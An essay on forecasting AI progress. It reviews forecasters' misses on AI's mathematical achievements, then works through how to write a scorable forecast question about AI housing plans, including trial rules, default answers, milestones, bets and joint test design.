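Forecasters have recently been too cautious about mathematics. Understanding AI reports that after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in September 2026, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November. If that proof counts, their Brier score on the question is 0.81, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

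One such miss is weak evidence, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, but other forecasts have also underestimated AI's progress. In 2025 the median expert on the panel expected AI to score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by the end of 2030. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the harder fourth tier. In spring 2026, experts also forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median forecast rose from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours, and METR had measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. These misses are not independent, since they all reflect the same surge in AI's ability at mathematics and programming.

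Other forecasters have been too bold. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI progress step by step, and a later grading found that actual progress was running behind its schedule. Demis Hassabis did better when he said early in 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. The Navier–Stokes result came about 20 months later, although from OpenAI.

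It is unclear whether Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, was wrong about the Riemann hypothesis, because reports of his forecast differ. Understanding AI reports that, shortly before the 2026 proof, he speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, which would be off by 24 years. Hindustan Times reports him as saying that people and AI might prove it by 2050, which is consistent with a proof in 2026.

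Even a carefully written question can draw a low forecast because of its resolution rules. The expert panel also forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. For this to count, the Clay Mathematics Institute must report a solution, and most of a panel of five mathematicians must agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible to make without AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave this only a 2% chance by the end of 2027 because the Clay Institute's rules require a two-year wait after publication.

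The 2027 question will therefore probably resolve to "No", although AI has already helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mayland would then earn a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004. If a computer-checked proof were enough for a "Yes", he would score 0.96, close to the worst possible. His forecast was good, but it was mostly about the Clay Institute. For 2030, when the wait matters less, he gave 40%, compared with a median of about 20%.

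The wait could be longer than the rules suggest. In *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary for Estonia's public broadcaster, Port writes that OpenAI has said it will not claim the Navier–Stokes prize and that the rules don't mention AI.

"Solved by AI" is no easier to define. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude, so the Riemann proof would not qualify. It is less clear whether the Navier–Stokes result would. Port writes that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours while mathematicians only coordinated them, but the European Mathematical Society described a collaboration. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of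 Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its headline but mathematicians at OpenAI in the summary below it.

Experts' forecasts about mathematics were too slow because they misjudged how soon AI would be able to do something. This doesn't show that their forecasts about wicked problems are also too slow, because proof that AI surpasses people at those depends on trials as well as on AI's ability. For example, a forecaster might expect AI to write better housing plans than planners by 2032. If she allows two years to recruit cities for a trial, three to run it and one to publish, she expects proof in 2038. If she learns that AI is already good enough in 2026, her date moves only to 2032, and if the cities refuse to take part, there will be no proof at all.

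Mayland was more optimistic than the median expert about the Millennium problems in 2030, but much less optimistic about self-driving taxis. He expected them to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%. He compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, as companies deal with regulations city by city. Nobody yet knows whether he is right about the taxis. Forecasts about wicked problems have no comparable track record, because hardly anybody has made one that could be scored.

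### A question about the city

A vague forecast might be that AI will be better than people at tackling homelessness by 2031. Suppose that in 2031, service managers prefer AI's plans in 30 of 40 blind comparisons, and street counts have fallen in most cities that use AI. But AI predicts evictions no better than caseworkers do, rents have fallen everywhere, and residents of two cities have voted down AI's plans. Without getting any facts wrong, an optimist could cite the managers' preferences and the street counts to call the forecast true, and a sceptic could cite the eviction predictions, rents and votes to call it false.

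A version of the question that someone could score would involve a trial that assigns cities by lottery to one of two groups. Cities in the first group would follow an AI system's housing plan for three years, while planners in the second group would write their cities' plans with the same AI. If at least 250 cities join the trial by the end of 2031, will the first group reduce the number of people sleeping outside more than the second?

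The rules behind that sentence have to be longer than the sentence.

| Clause | Rule | Argument it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The count covers people sleeping in the open, in tents or in vehicles, in the city and in towns within 30 km, plus homeless people in jail that night | Whether moving or arresting people counts as progress |
| AI's role | Cities in the AI group follow its plan unless a step is illegal, and publish every departure from it | Whether the AI or the staff made the decisions |
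| Comparator | Planners have the same budget, records and AI system, including updates, and may ignore its advice | Whether AI only beat people who lacked AI |
| Standard | Outcomes: the percentage change in the count over three years, by counters who don't know the city's group | Whether an admired plan is enough |
| Dates | The lottery takes place by 31 December 2031, and researchers publish by 31 December 2036 | Whether AI just needs more time |
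| Who decides | Three evaluators of social programmes, named at the start and without ties to AI companies or the cities, vote on any dispute | Whether the winner marked its own work |
| No trial | The question is void, and nobody receives a score | Whether a missing trial counts against AI |

The rules also need to define a win and a loss. The answer could be "yes" if the 95% interval for the AI group's advantage is entirely above zero. Otherwise, it would be "no" if the interval is entirely below five percentage points, and "unclear" if it is not. With 125 cities in each group, and the earlier assumptions about how much street counts vary, a real advantage of five points would produce a "yes" 80% of the time, an "unclear" 17.5% and a "no" 2.5%. If AI had no advantage, the "yes" and "no" figures would swap. Without the "unclear" category, many inconclusive trials would be counted as losses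 for AI.

The default answer, in the last row of the table, can greatly change a forecast. In the Millennium question, the Forecasting Research Institute chose "No" as the default if no credible report appeared. That is reasonable for mathematics, where a solution would be hard to miss. But suppose there is a 5% chance that 250 cities ever join such a trial, and a 40% chance that AI wins if they do. With "No" as the default, the right forecast is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. A reader would take that as strong doubt about AI, when it mostly reflects doubt that the trial will happen. It is better to ask separately whether the trial will happen and who will win if it does.

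The chance of AI winning could be lower than 40% if a government simply ordered the trial tomorrow. Cities are more likely to join after AI has done well in smaller studies, so if the trial takes place, AI is probably already promising.

Someone who thinks homelessness is mainly about untreated illness may still reject the street count as a measure, but the rules at least make the choice of measure visible before anyone knows which side it favours.

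A forecasting question also needs a rule for changes made after it opens. For its FrontierMath question, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that if anyone altered the existing problems, it would try to have AI systems tested on the April 2025 version. Epoch AI later corrected many of those problems. The rule keeps the question the same for everyone, although a model might now lose marks for giving a right answer to a faulty problem. A similar rule for the city might keep the original definition of sleeping outside even if the national government adopted a new one in 2033.

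### Milestones, bets and joint tests

A forecast that nobody can check until 2036 is of little use to a council writing next year's budget. Earlier milestones can help if forecasters say beforehand how much each would change their minds. METR (2025) tried something like this with the Forecasting Research Institute in a small pilot. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted what would happen to society if AI systems achieved certain hypothetical results.

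For the city, one milestone might be that by the end of 2028, AI predicts the results of ten housing lotteries more accurately than caseworkers who use AI. Take an optimist who thinks AI has a 60% chance of winning the city trial, and a sceptic who says 10%:

| | Chance of the milestone | Chance of winning the trial if it is met | Chance of winning the trial if it is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 65% | 40% |
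| Sceptic | 20% | 30% | 5% |

The numbers in each row have to be consistent with the person's overall forecast. For the sceptic, 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If she had said that meeting the milestone would raise her forecast to 60%, that case alone would contribute 12%, which is more than her total, so she would have to change one of her numbers. Whether or not the milestone was met, the gap between the two people's forecasts would shrink from 50 percentage points to 35 by the start of 2029.

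They could also bet on it. If each stakes $100 at even odds, both expect to gain $60 on average, so both should be willing. A bet discourages people from stating probabilities they don't believe, although $100 will not discourage a company with billions at stake in the answer. Betting on the city trial would be harder. Astral Codex Ten notes that prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional questions, partly because they must refund everybody if the condition never comes true. In this case, they might hold people's money for five years before refunding it.

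Opponents can also design the test together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century work together on forecasts relevant to the dispute. A similar group, including housing staff and people who have slept outside, could do the same for wicked problems. It would have to choose a measure, such as the street count, before seeing any results.

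The group should also write down in advance the reasons its members might give for rejecting the result. If AI loses, the optimist may say that the model was out of date or that the cities departed from its plan too often. If AI wins, the sceptic may say that the cities were unusually united, so the problem was never very wicked. Any of these objections could be true, so the optimist could state now how many departures would invalidate the trial, and the sceptic could insist on surveying residents before it starts to measure how divided each city is.
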